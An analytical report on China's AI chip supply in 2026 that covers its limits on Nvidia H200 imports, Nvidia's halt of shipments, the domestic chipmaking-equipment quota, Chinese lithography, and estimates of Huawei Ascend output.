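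In its filing, Nvidia describes the American licences as covering "small amounts" of H200s. Ten buyers with 100,000 chips each would have a million, which is about as many as outside estimates of the US volume cap and, at $27 billion, a large amount even for Nvidia. Probably few buyers had licences for close to the full 100,000 by July.

Even by the most generous count, about 120,000 H200s went to Chinese customers between January and October 2026. That is roughly 6 percent of what they had ordered in January and about an eighth of what the US cap would have allowed.

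### Nvidia stops selling

Nvidia ended the trade on 17 November 2026. Kress, who had become interim chief executive after co-founder Jensen Huang resigned, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China", according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

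Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That alone is little proof that sales there have ended, because Nvidia also left China out of its May and August forecasts. The August forecast came just after Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, and Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth. In November, however, Kress also said plainly that shipments had stopped.

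Beijing may well have been responsible for the end of Nvidia's H200 sales to China, since it had admitted so few chips that Nvidia could give up the business at little cost. China accounted for about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the 2028 financial year from 70 to about 75 percent on that quarter's earnings call. To explain why most deliveries had already failed, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, who thinks that Beijing prefers building demand for its own chips to relying on better ones from Nvidia.

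But Chinese refusal does not explain why Nvidia would give up the part of the trade that Beijing did allow, which had more than doubled in a quarter. American politics may be one reason. The day before the call, Washington issued its rules against serving Chinese customers remotely from foreign data centres. Huang, who had negotiated the H200 arrangement with Trump and was its main defender, had resigned five days before the call. The same day, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee export controls and national security. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", Deccan Chronicle reported. Nvidia also had more orders for its newer chips than it could fill, which may have been a further reason.

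Without a stated reason, one can conclude at most that Beijing's restrictions made the China business small and Nvidia's own situation made it not worth pursuing. Low sales from January to October mainly reflected Chinese refusal. Sales after November also reflect the supplier's decision, so they no longer show how many H200s Beijing would have let in.

### What Chinese companies were still willing to pay

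H200 prices inside China suggest that demand was strong. By the end of October 2026 sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person quoted by AsiaOne. That is about 750,000 yuan ($104,000) per chip, including its share of the server. Nvidia's price for the chip alone was about a quarter of that. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow China to buy, cost more than 20 million yuan.

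The price tripled in the year when the US made the H200 legal to export. Legal exports didn't bring it down because Beijing blocked most of the chips, while demand for AI grew quickly and customs checks made smuggling harder. Some of the rise probably has nothing to do with policy, because a worldwide shortage of memory chips has made all servers more expensive. The exact figure is also uncertain, since it comes from a single source's account of asking prices in an unofficial market. But an increase is believable, because buyers with easy access to equally good domestic chips would not pay so much.

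Large companies also turned to weaker American hardware. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which US rules allow the company to export. At list price, the orders were worth more than $35 billion, or about $11,700 a card.

These are orders, and the H200 showed that orders can far exceed deliveries. Nvidia does not seem to have counted on these sales, at least as data-centre revenue, since its forecast assumes no such revenue from China. The companies may also have ordered more chips than they needed, expecting officials to approve only some of them. Even so, ordering so many second-rate chips suggests that they could not get enough domestic accelerators or did not want to depend on them alone. The orders would not have made sense for a company that could fill its data centres with Huawei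 chips of similar price and performance.

This demand is direct evidence of the companies' interests but only indirect evidence of the government's, since companies bear little of the harm that imports do to domestic chipmakers. A high price in the unofficial market does show that refusal was expensive. Companies lost money and had their work delayed because of a policy that benefited Huawei and Cambricon.

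### Security, bargaining, industry or rationing

Chinese officials have said very little about their reasons. When journalists asked about the July approvals, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said China opposed the "weaponisation" of technology and trade, but did not mention that China was itself keeping the chips out. Outsiders have proposed four explanations, which predict somewhat different behaviour.

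Security is the reason the Chinese government has given most openly for refusing the chips, and the concern has some basis. American legislators have proposed location tracking for exported chips, and the H200 passes through a laboratory in the United States on its way to China, which is unlikely to reassure anyone worried about tampering. The early guidance against the H20 was strictest for government work, which is consistent with a fear of spying.

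Later events fit the security explanation less well. The companies that received H200s, including ByteDance and Tencent, were among those that hold the most personal data in China. It would be strange for officials to approve these purchases if they believed that the chips leaked information. Subsidies and procurement lists that favour Chinese chips also do not depend on whether a foreign chip has passed an inspection. The Cyberspace Administration asked Nvidia for an explanation in July 2025, but no report suggests that a satisfactory answer would have lifted the restrictions that followed.

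A milder version of the security concern is more plausible. Chinese officials may worry more about Washington cutting off supply, as it did with the H20 in April 2025, than about secret functions in the chips. Importing fewer chips, or keeping them out of services that millions of people use every day, would reduce the damage from a cutoff.

Others see the refusal as a bargaining tactic. Modern Diplomacy suggested in January 2026 that Beijing was testing its leverage before Trump's planned April visit, hoping for wider concessions on technology controls. The history gives this some support, since Trump offered the much more powerful H200 four months after China refused the H20. But Huang had also spent months lobbying for the H200, and the decision followed broader trade talks, so the refusal of the H20 may have had little to do with the offer.

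If Beijing were refusing chips as a bluff to win concessions, the refusal should be easy to reverse. Some of it is. Beijing could withdraw its window guidance and release the chips waiting in Hong Kong within weeks if it got what it wanted. Its orders to data centres to remove foreign chips are harder to undo, as is a procurement list that commits public bodies to Huawei and Cambricon. The block also lasted from January to November, a long time to hold a negotiating position while Chinese AI companies were desperately short of computing power. No report from the period names a concession that would have ended it. Bargaining may have influenced the timing of particular decisions, such as the block in the week of the American announcement, but it does not explain the policy as a whole well.

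Industrial policy explains more. Measures aimed at data centres, such as cheap electricity and approved lists, favour Chinese chips because they are Chinese. Companies applying for H200s had to show that a domestic chip would not meet their needs. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that regulators had acted against the RTX Pro 6000D after concluding that Chinese chips now matched or beat what Nvidia could sell in China under US rules. That would explain why Beijing kept out nearly all the permitted chips in 2025, when they offered little that Huawei's could not, but later let in some H200s, which were clearly better.

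The policy seems to have helped the companies it was meant to help. Huang said in a May 2026 interview that Nvidia had ceded the Chinese market and that Huawei and others were doing well there, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026). He had an interest in saying so, because it strengthened Nvidia's case for looser US rules. American controls had also caused much of the shift away from Nvidia before China refused any chips. Still, Huang put Nvidia's share of the market at zero, down from 95 percent.

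Beijing has rationed the H200 rather than banned it, so protecting Huawei cannot be its only aim. The Information reported in July that officials would allow the H200 for training models and wanted companies to put Chinese chips first for inference, which is running a finished model for users. This division makes technical sense because training ties thousands of chips together for weeks, so it depends heavily on fast connections and mature software, where Nvidia is strongest. Inference splits more easily into separate jobs that a few chips can handle, and a somewhat slower chip still gives a useful answer. It is also a large and growing market in which domestic chipmakers can gain orders and experience.

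The quantities match this reading. Ten thousand H200s could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in perhaps a year at realistic speeds. That is enough for a leading company to train one competitive model at a time, but far too few chips to serve hundreds of millions of users, which would require domestic chips or chips rented abroad. Analysts quoted by Feng called the July decision a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the shortage for training while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Wendy Chang of MERICS called the approvals a "reality check" for China's chip ambitions.

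China's rationing of chip imports and its industrial policy are nearly one policy. China considers imports worthwhile only up to a point, roughly where it has enough chips for training but not for inference. That point could plausibly be about 120,000 of the two million chips ordered.

The RTX Pro 5500 is hard to reconcile with this account. Three million weaker cards look much better suited to inference than to training, and they would compete with the domestic chips that Beijing wants companies to use for inference. If officials let the cards in, the shortage of computing power has become serious enough to outweigh protecting Chinese chipmakers, at least for a time. If officials stop them at the border, as they did the RTX Pro 6000D, the orders will have changed nothing. Reports in early November described only the orders.

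## Quotas for domestic chipmaking equipment

China also limits imports of chipmaking equipment. A company that wants to build or expand a chip factory has to show that at least half of its equipment comes from Chinese makers. American, Japanese, South Korean and European firms are still allowed to sell China many of the machines this rule excludes, so the policy resembles China's refusal of the H200, one step earlier in the supply chain.

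### The 50 percent rule

The Chinese government has not published the rule, which became known through Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), based on three people familiar with it. Chipmakers need state approval to add capacity, and in the months before the article appeared, officials had told applicants to use procurement tenders to prove that they met the requirement. In a tender, the factory invites bids for its machines and records the winners, so officials can calculate the Chinese share of the orders before production starts. They usually reject applications that fall short. One source said officials would like the share to be much higher than half and eventually want factories to use no foreign equipment.

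Reuters' sources referred only to "authorities". The most likely enforcer is the National Development and Reform Commission, which reviews large industrial projects and also approves purchases of the H200. Whichever agency is responsible, the quota is window guidance (informal official instruction) with unusually strong enforcement, since a chipmaker that ignores it cannot build its factory. Enforcement probably weakens once the factory opens, because tenders show what a company ordered but not how it uses the machines. A manager who distrusts a Chinese machine could still give it the easier work.

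Officials make exceptions when Chinese suppliers cannot deliver enough. They also relax the requirement for advanced production lines, including those that make AI accelerators, where Chinese equipment is not fully available. The rule is therefore strictest for factories that make memory and older kinds of chips, and least strict for the factories that matter most for AI.

The trade-policy register Global Trade Alert lists the rule as a local content requirement in force since 31 December 2025. That date comes from the press coverage, and officials had already been applying the rule for some months by then. Because there is no official text, outsiders don't know how officials treat a Chinese machine full of imported parts. They also don't know whether "half" refers to the number of machines or to the money spent on them, which makes a large difference.

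### Guaranteed orders as a subsidy for learning

A new machine needs a lot of work after it leaves the toolmaker. Etching, for example, carves circuit patterns into wafers, the silicon discs on which factories build chips. Engineers have to adjust the gases, temperature and power for each layer, and some faults appear only after thousands of wafers. A toolmaker therefore needs a working factory to improve its machines, but the factory loses wafers and time by helping.

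A hypothetical example shows why chipmakers don't buy domestic equipment voluntarily. Suppose a foreign etching machine costs $4 million and a Chinese one $3 million, but the Chinese machine ruins an extra $2 million worth of wafers while its maker is still learning. The Chinese machine then costs $1 million more overall, so a factory free to choose would buy the foreign one. Suppose also that the experience of ten installations would cut the wafer loss to $0.5 million. The Chinese machine would then be $0.5 million cheaper overall, and factories would buy it without a quota. The first ten purchases would lose $10 million in total, and the next twenty would recover that amount. But the gains would go to the toolmaker and to later buyers, including the first buyers' competitors.

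A quota addresses this by making every factory that expands take a share of the early losses. The state also funds the industry through a national chip fund, whose third phase raised 344 billion yuan ($49 billion) in 2024. That money can pay a toolmaker's engineers, but they also need a production line to learn on, which it cannot provide. If the machines never improved, the quota would only be a tax on Chinese chipmakers, of $1 million a machine in this example.

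Domestic toolmakers have improved at etching. Naura, China's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, successfully installed its etching tools on 14-nanometre production lines, and by the end of 2025 it was testing them on a more advanced 7-nanometre line at SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker. One of Reuters' sources credited the quota with speeding up Naura's progress. Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a smaller rival, has also taken work that used to go to Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

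Much of Chinese toolmakers' progress came before the quota. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until American restrictions in 2023 left it with no choice. Reuters reported in April 2026 that the memory maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) had begun working more closely with AMEC after Washington put YMTC on a trade blacklist in December 2022. According to the South China Morning Post, YMTC asked its suppliers to remove logos from their equipment to make it harder for Washington to punish them. The bans gave Chinese toolmakers their first serious customers, and the quota then gave them the same advantage in equipment that foreign firms could still sell.

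Sales figures have the same problem. Naura's revenue rose 30 percent in the first half of 2025 and AMEC's rose 44 percent, mostly before officials were enforcing the rule. The quota was in force by the first half of 2026, when eight leading Chinese toolmakers grew by 14 to 69 percent. But *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion* (Chen, 2026) also cites the boom in AI investment and memory factories, which would have raised sales anyway.

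One drawback of this learning for chipmakers has been worse products. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to find out how they were made, examined a YMTC memory chip and believed that at least some of the equipment used to make it was Chinese. The chip was smaller and simpler than it might have been, and TechInsights thought YMTC had designed it that way because immature Chinese tools were producing a high proportion of faulty chips. A smaller chip is less likely to contain a defect.

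### How much of the equipment is Chinese

Chinese machines made up about 35 percent of those installed in the country's chip factories in 2025, up from about 25 percent a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). They accounted for only about 23 percent of Chinese companies' spending on new equipment that year. Both figures come from JiWei, a Chinese research firm. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, reports both and explains the difference.

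The newspaper describes the 35 percent as a share of all the machines in the factories, old and new. That is hard to believe, because the stock of machines changes slowly. If purchases in 2025 had added a fifth to that stock, 85 percent of the new machines would have had to be Chinese to lift the share from 25 to 35 percent. Each of those Chinese machines would have had to cost about a twentieth as much as a foreign one to account for only 23 percent of spending. The 35 percent more likely covers machines installed during the year.

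On that reading, the two figures fit together well. If 35 percent of the machines took 23 percent of the money, the average Chinese machine cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one. Chinese makers charge less, and they sell very few of the most expensive types. At the same relative price, a factory that bought half its machines from Chinese makers would spend about 36 percent of its budget on them. It would meet a 50 percent quota if officials counted machines, but not if they counted money.

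The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the Chinese share at only 10 to 15 percent before the US controls. The CSIS paper *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* also uses the 35 percent figure, but calls it a share of the market. On that basis China passed a national target of 30 percent for 2025, though it missed the target by value.

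A country can also have a strong chip industry with a low share of domestic equipment. South Korean toolmakers supply around 20 percent of the machines in the country's chip factories, which include some of the best memory plants in the world. Samsung and SK Hynix can rely on foreign equipment because they do not expect their suppliers' governments to block sales to their South Korean factories.

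The average hides large differences between types of machine:

| Type of machine | What it does | Chinese share | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnaces | Heat wafers to grow or alter layers | 60% | Naura's share at SMIC's 28-nanometre production only |
| Cleaning and resist removal | Wash wafers and strip off used coatings | About 50% | Analysts' estimate of self-sufficiency, late 2025 |
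| Etching and deposition | Carve material away and lay thin films down | 40% | CSIS, share of the Chinese market |
| Inspection | Find defects and measure features | Low | No firm figure; YMTC still depends on imports |
| Lithography | Print the circuit pattern with light | Very low | ASML dominates the market |

The furnace figure overstates China's progress because it covers only one customer and an older generation of chip. CSIS thinks the gains in etching and deposition probably also reflect sales of tools for older generations.

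### Meeting the quota without Chinese lithography

The budget below is a made-up example for a new factory with $5 billion to spend on equipment. The split is roughly what a maker of logic chips, such as processors, might choose. The factory buys no Chinese lithography equipment and hardly any Chinese inspection equipment.

| Type of machine | Budget ($ million) | Chinese share | Spent on Chinese machines ($ million) |
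|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | 1,200 | 0% | 0 |
| Inspection | 600 | 10% | 60 |
| Etching | 1,100 | 70% | 770 |
| Deposition | 1,100 | 70% | 770 |
| Cleaning and resist removal | 400 | 90% | 360 |
| Polishing | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Furnaces and other | 400 | 90% | 360 |
| Total | 5,000 | 50% | 2,500 |

The factory meets the quota exactly, measured by money. But if ASML stopped supplying lithography machines, the factory could not make a single working chip, because almost every layer of a chip starts with a printed pattern. Its $2.5 billion worth of Chinese machines would sit idle. How well a factory could survive a cut-off depends on the equipment category with the lowest domestic share, which here is lithography, at zero.

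At today's Chinese shares (40 percent for etching and deposition, about 50 percent for cleaning, and the same assumed for polishing and furnaces), and with no Chinese lithography or inspection equipment, the factory in the example would spend about 28 percent of its budget on Chinese machines. That is fairly close to JiWei's 23 percent for the whole country. To reach 50 percent, the factory has to raise the Chinese share of its etching and deposition equipment from 40 to 70 percent. The quota therefore puts most pressure on the types of machine where Chinese makers are already competitive and almost none on lithography.

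It also has a ceiling, because lithography and inspection take 36 percent of this budget. If both stayed entirely foreign, the factory could not go beyond 64 percent domestic equipment. Officials who want factories with only Chinese equipment can't get there by raising the quota unless they also have Chinese lithography machines that work.

### Why YMTC can aim for 70 percent

YMTC, China's largest maker of NAND flash, plans to exceed that ceiling. NAND flash is the memory that stores data in phones and data centres. The company intends to get 60 to 70 percent of the equipment for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers, according to Reuters' sources cited in Jornal 24 Horas' *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (2026). In its third factory, due to start production in late 2026, a little over half of the equipment is Chinese.

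Quotas for domestic equipment are easier to meet in NAND production. Manufacturers improve most chips by printing smaller features, which takes better lithography. Makers of modern NAND stack more layers of memory cells instead, and can go from 128 layers to 232 or more than 300 with the same lithography. The hard part is etching narrow holes through the whole stack, which is 7 to 10 thousandths of a millimetre thick. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold* points out that this moves the difficulty from lithography, China's weakest type of equipment, to etching, one of its strongest. Naura already supplies etching machines for chips with more than 300 layers.

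Suppose that a NAND factory in the invented budget spends 14 percent on lithography and 10 percent on inspection, all of it on foreign equipment. The ceiling on the domestic share then rises to 76 percent. Chinese makers would have to win 79 percent of the remaining budget to meet a target of 60 percent, and 92 percent to meet a target of 70 percent. Both targets are arithmetically possible, but the higher one leaves almost no room for foreign machines in any category that Chinese firms can supply. This suggests that YMTC may be counting machines rather than spending, or that it expects some Chinese inspection equipment to be ready.

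YMTC's record is a reason for caution. Li reports in *China's YMTC aims for fully local chip production, but can it deliver?* that when YMTC set up the company for its third factory, market sources spoke of equipping the factory entirely with Chinese machines. The Chinese share turned out to be just over half. YMTC has placed no formal orders for the fourth factory, and construction will not begin until 2027.

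Still, YMTC is a good test of the quota, because it is doing well commercially while it absorbs the costs. In the second quarter of 2026 it had 38.5 percent of the Chinese NAND market, up from 28 percent in 2025 and ahead of Samsung. Three new factories should more than double its output of 200,000 wafers a month. Seventeen equipment, materials and parts suppliers have signed up for projects worth more than 6 billion yuan near its factories, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC builds China chip supply chain around Wuhan fabs* (2026). The new factories will also make some DRAM, the type of memory chip used to build high-bandwidth memory. Equipment that Chinese makers first proved on storage chips could therefore eventually help produce high-bandwidth memory, which China's AI industry is short of.

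### Chinese lithography in late 2026

China's most advanced chipmakers rely on immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to make finer lines. Washington and the Dutch government have kept ASML's better EUV machines out of China, so immersion DUV is the best lithography that Chinese factories can buy. One exposure is enough for 28-nanometre-class chips. To make 7-nanometre chips, a factory exposes the same layer several times, and each extra exposure takes time and must line up almost perfectly with the one before.

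ASML had 98.7 percent of the market for these machines in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). That month the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, expected China to produce them on a commercial scale only in the mid-2030s.

In late July 2026, Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was reported to have started making immersion deep ultraviolet lithography machines. Founded in August 2023, it combined teams from China's older lithography firm, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei that had begun testing a prototype in 2025. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report, cites plans for about five machines in 2026 and about twenty in 2027. The expected customers were the contract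 chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. Aishengna had delivered the first five machines by the end of July, and factory trials had begun, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

The forecast and the deliveries are compatible, because five machines on trial are a long way from commercial scale. ASML sells more than a hundred immersion machines a year. Reuters' source said Aishengna's machines are well short of ASML's and need more testing. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase noted that a factory needs machines that stay accurate, fast and reliable over thousands of wafers. Accuracy matters especially for 7-nanometre chips, where errors between exposures add up, so a machine that worked well at 28 nanometres might still be of little use for making AI accelerators. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first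 domestic immersion DUV*, forecast that the first viable Chinese machine for 7-nanometre production would arrive in 2038. That date is a guess, and observers have underestimated Chinese toolmakers before, but 7-nanometre chips are harder to print than 28-nanometre ones.

Procurement records also suggest that the industry is small. State-affiliated bodies placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025. The orders were worth about 850 million yuan ($120 million), roughly the price of one or two of ASML's immersion machines. The average order was about $290,000, so most must have been for parts or simple equipment.

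A Chinese lithography machine would remove only part of the chokepoint. The machine prints onto a light-sensitive coating called photoresist, and Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the kind that immersion machines need. Most of it comes from Japan. If Japan stopped those sales, Chinese factories would have to replace the photoresist as well as the machine.

Domestic EUV machines are further away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype, which is still years from production. Former ASML engineers reportedly assembled it in Shenzhen with parts from older ASML machines.

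Chinese chipmakers already own many imported immersion machines and keep buying more. China accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. The chipmakers can therefore keep improving their chips while Chinese lithography lags. Yu (2026) thought this possible in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*.

### What foreign toolmakers and their governments lose

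ASML has lost little to the quota so far because its customers have no Chinese alternative to buy. The makers of etching, deposition and cleaning machines have much more to lose. If a factory raised the Chinese share of its equipment spending from 23 to 50 percent, the foreign share would fall from 77 to 50 percent, and foreign suppliers would lose about a third of their revenue from that factory. Total Chinese spending on equipment would have to grow by 54 percent to make up for it.

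China's spending on chipmaking equipment has grown fast enough to hide much of foreign toolmakers' lost sales. Many American toolmakers told CSIS in 2025 that their sales to China were still rising, but by much less than they would have if Chinese customers weren't trying to replace American equipment. If China's factory-building slows, foreign makers of easily replaced machines will probably see their sales there fall sharply.

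Foreign toolmakers' governments also lose some of the leverage that servicing gives them. Chipmaking machines need regular repairs, parts and software from their makers, so a supplier can hurt a factory years after the sale by withdrawing its engineers. When American restrictions stopped Lam from servicing some of its machines in China, Naura developed replacements for their electrostatic chucks, which hold wafers in place during processing. The chucks wear out, and the machines would have stopped without new ones. Naura's replacements kept them running and gave Naura experience with a part that its own machines also need. A factory that uses only Naura's machines doesn't need Lam's engineers.

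A ban on exporting machines that China can replace therefore has less and less effect. In the invented factory, the quota has already taken 70 percent of the budget away from foreign etching machines. An American ban would hurt the factory on the remaining 30 percent, at least until it found substitutes, and those orders would go to Naura and AMEC. The ban could take away much more only if Chinese officials relaxed the quota.

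In lithography, by contrast, American pressure has kept EUV machines out of China for years, and a Chinese version is still a prototype. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would extend the ban to immersion DUV machines throughout China. It would give allies, including the Netherlands and Japan, 150 days to adopt similar rules. Analysts at Bernstein thought the bill could hold China's capacity for advanced chips at its current level. The bill would also ban cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures, but the effect of that ban is harder to predict because Chinese etching tools have improved so quickly.

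The threat of such a ban gives SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT a reason to put up with Aishengna's early machines, just as the 2023 restrictions gave SMIC a reason to try Naura's. Naura's etching tools went from rejection to trials at 7 nanometres in only a few years. Lithography machines are much harder to build, and SMIC cannot test many of them while Aishengna makes only twenty a year.

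## How far Chinese AI chips can replace imports

In late 2026, Huawei's newest AI chip does about half as much arithmetic per second as an H200, and Huawei cannot make up the difference by producing more chips because it is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By the estimates below, Chinese firms will produce the equivalent of about 1.1 million H200s in 2026. If Beijing had admitted the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, China would have added about 50% more computing power that year.

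### Ascend chips beside Nvidia's

Huawei makes two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same processor. The 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, has slow memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has much faster memory. The table gives each chip's total processing performance (TPP), calculated from the speeds in Epoch AI's study of Huawei's output.

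| Chip | TPP | Arithmetic, H200 = 1 | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | About 12,500 | 0.79 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 0.51 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 0.51 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 8.8 | 22 |

The 950 scores lower than the 910C it replaces. Huawei shrank the chip's two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres each, probably because a larger share of smaller dies come out working. The 950 may still be better in practice because it has built-in support for the 8-bit numbers that many AI models now use, which the 910C lacks.

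The 950DT's weakness in arithmetic matters less for work that depends on memory bandwidth. If a 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, matching the arithmetic of one $27,000 H200 takes about $39,600 worth of 950DTs. But at that price, the 950DT costs $5,000 per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, compared with about $5,600 for the H200.

Chinese companies complained in 2025 that domestic chips needed more electricity than the H20. The H200 does about six times the H20's arithmetic for less than twice the power, so domestic chips must trail it in energy efficiency by even more, at least for work limited by arithmetic. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation, which includes the B300.

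Huawei's CANN software is years behind Nvidia's CUDA, which developers have used and improved for much longer. Software can matter more than the chip. In tests that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia hardware produced 1,920 units of text a second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another. Comparing chips by their specifications therefore probably overstates how well Huawei's perform relative to Nvidia's.

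Huawei does best when it connects many chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, which together can do about as much arithmetic as 300 H200s. Nvidia's rack of 72 B300s can do about as much as 250 H200s. Huawei's system needs more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's, along with the cables, switches and electricity they require. Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in its next system, but at that size traffic between distant chips has to share links that can become congested.

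Huawei could soon match Nvidia's H200 chip for chip. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has moved up the Ascend 960DT, the training version of its next chip, by three quarters. The chip is now due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is twice the H200's bandwidth. If Huawei also doubles the 950's arithmetic speed, as it says it will, the 960DT will equal the H200 on that measure, though Nvidia will be selling its newer Rubin chips by then.

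Cambricon, the best-known Chinese chip designer after Huawei, has published much less about its current chips, so outsiders cannot judge their performance as precisely. It may also have trouble making enough of them. It aims to produce 500,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but it shipped only about 100,000 in the first half of the year.

### Why Huawei cannot simply make more

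Much of Huawei's recent output has used dies made in Taiwan by TSMC. Huawei got around export controls and stockpiled more than 2.9 million of these Ascend dies, according to figures from the consultancy SemiAnalysis reported by The Decoder. In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out within nine months, leaving Huawei to rely on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

SMIC prints about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin, and a smaller proportion of its dies work. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, 70 percent of which work. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of dies of 800 square millimetres would work. The same calculation gives 18 percent for the dies in Huawei's 910C and 35 percent for the smaller ones in its 950. Because more of the smaller dies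 also fit on each wafer, Huawei would get more than three times as many working dies per wafer with the 950 as with the 910C.

Even so, SMIC probably has enough wafers for Huawei. About 145 of the 950's dies fit on a wafer. If 35 percent work, each wafer yields about 50 dies, enough for 25 chips, and 1.5 million chips a year would take 5,000 wafers a month. SMIC's advanced capacity should reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, by the conservative estimate in SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. If only 10 percent of the dies worked, Huawei would still need less than a third of that capacity. Smaller customers may run short of wafers, because Huawei's phone chips use the same production lines. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for SMIC's capacity could sharply limit Cambricon's growth.

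SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At that pace, a wafer that SMIC started in May 2026 would not become a chip until 2027.

Memory is the tighter limit. Before the United States restricted HBM in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei. Each 910C uses eight stacks. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei entered 2026 with enough stacks left for only 280,000 more 910Cs and will use them up that year. These stacks are also an older type that does not fit the 950DT.

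CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the main hope for replacing imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company planned to begin making HBM3E, the type used in the H200, although as few as 20 percent of its chips were usable. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) puts SK Hynix's yield at around 70 percent. At those rates, CXMT has to process about 3.5 wafers to get as many usable chips as SK Hynix gets from one. Stacking lowers yields because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If a factory adds each of eight layers successfully 85 percent of the time, only 27 percent of its stacks work. At 96 percent per layer, 72 percent work.

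Huawei can get around the HBM shortage by smuggling foreign HBM or by using ordinary memory. It seems to have used ordinary memory in the 950PR, probably something like the low-power memory found in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. As a result, the 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C.

A better processor does not help much while memory is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM will be enough for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, if each has 96 gigabytes. The same memory would be enough for only 80,000 of the newer Ascend 960DTs, which together would do about a third less arithmetic than the 950DTs.

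### Output in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. In H200 equivalents, each Ascend counts as its TPP divided by the H200's. Epoch AI gives its totals in H100 equivalents, which are the same in H200 equivalents because the two chips have the same TPP.

| Chip made in 2026 | Units | Source of memory | H200 equivalents, arithmetic | H200 equivalents, memory bandwidth |
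|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese, not HBM | 379,000 | 250,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 339,000 | 287,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 121,000 | 200,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 | 67,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | About 880,000 | About 800,000 |

The same method gives roughly 530,000 H200 equivalents for 2025, assuming two 910Cs for every 910B, an older chip with half the 910C's arithmetic performance. The total arithmetic performance of the chips produced will therefore grow by about two-thirds in 2026, although the number of chips will nearly double.

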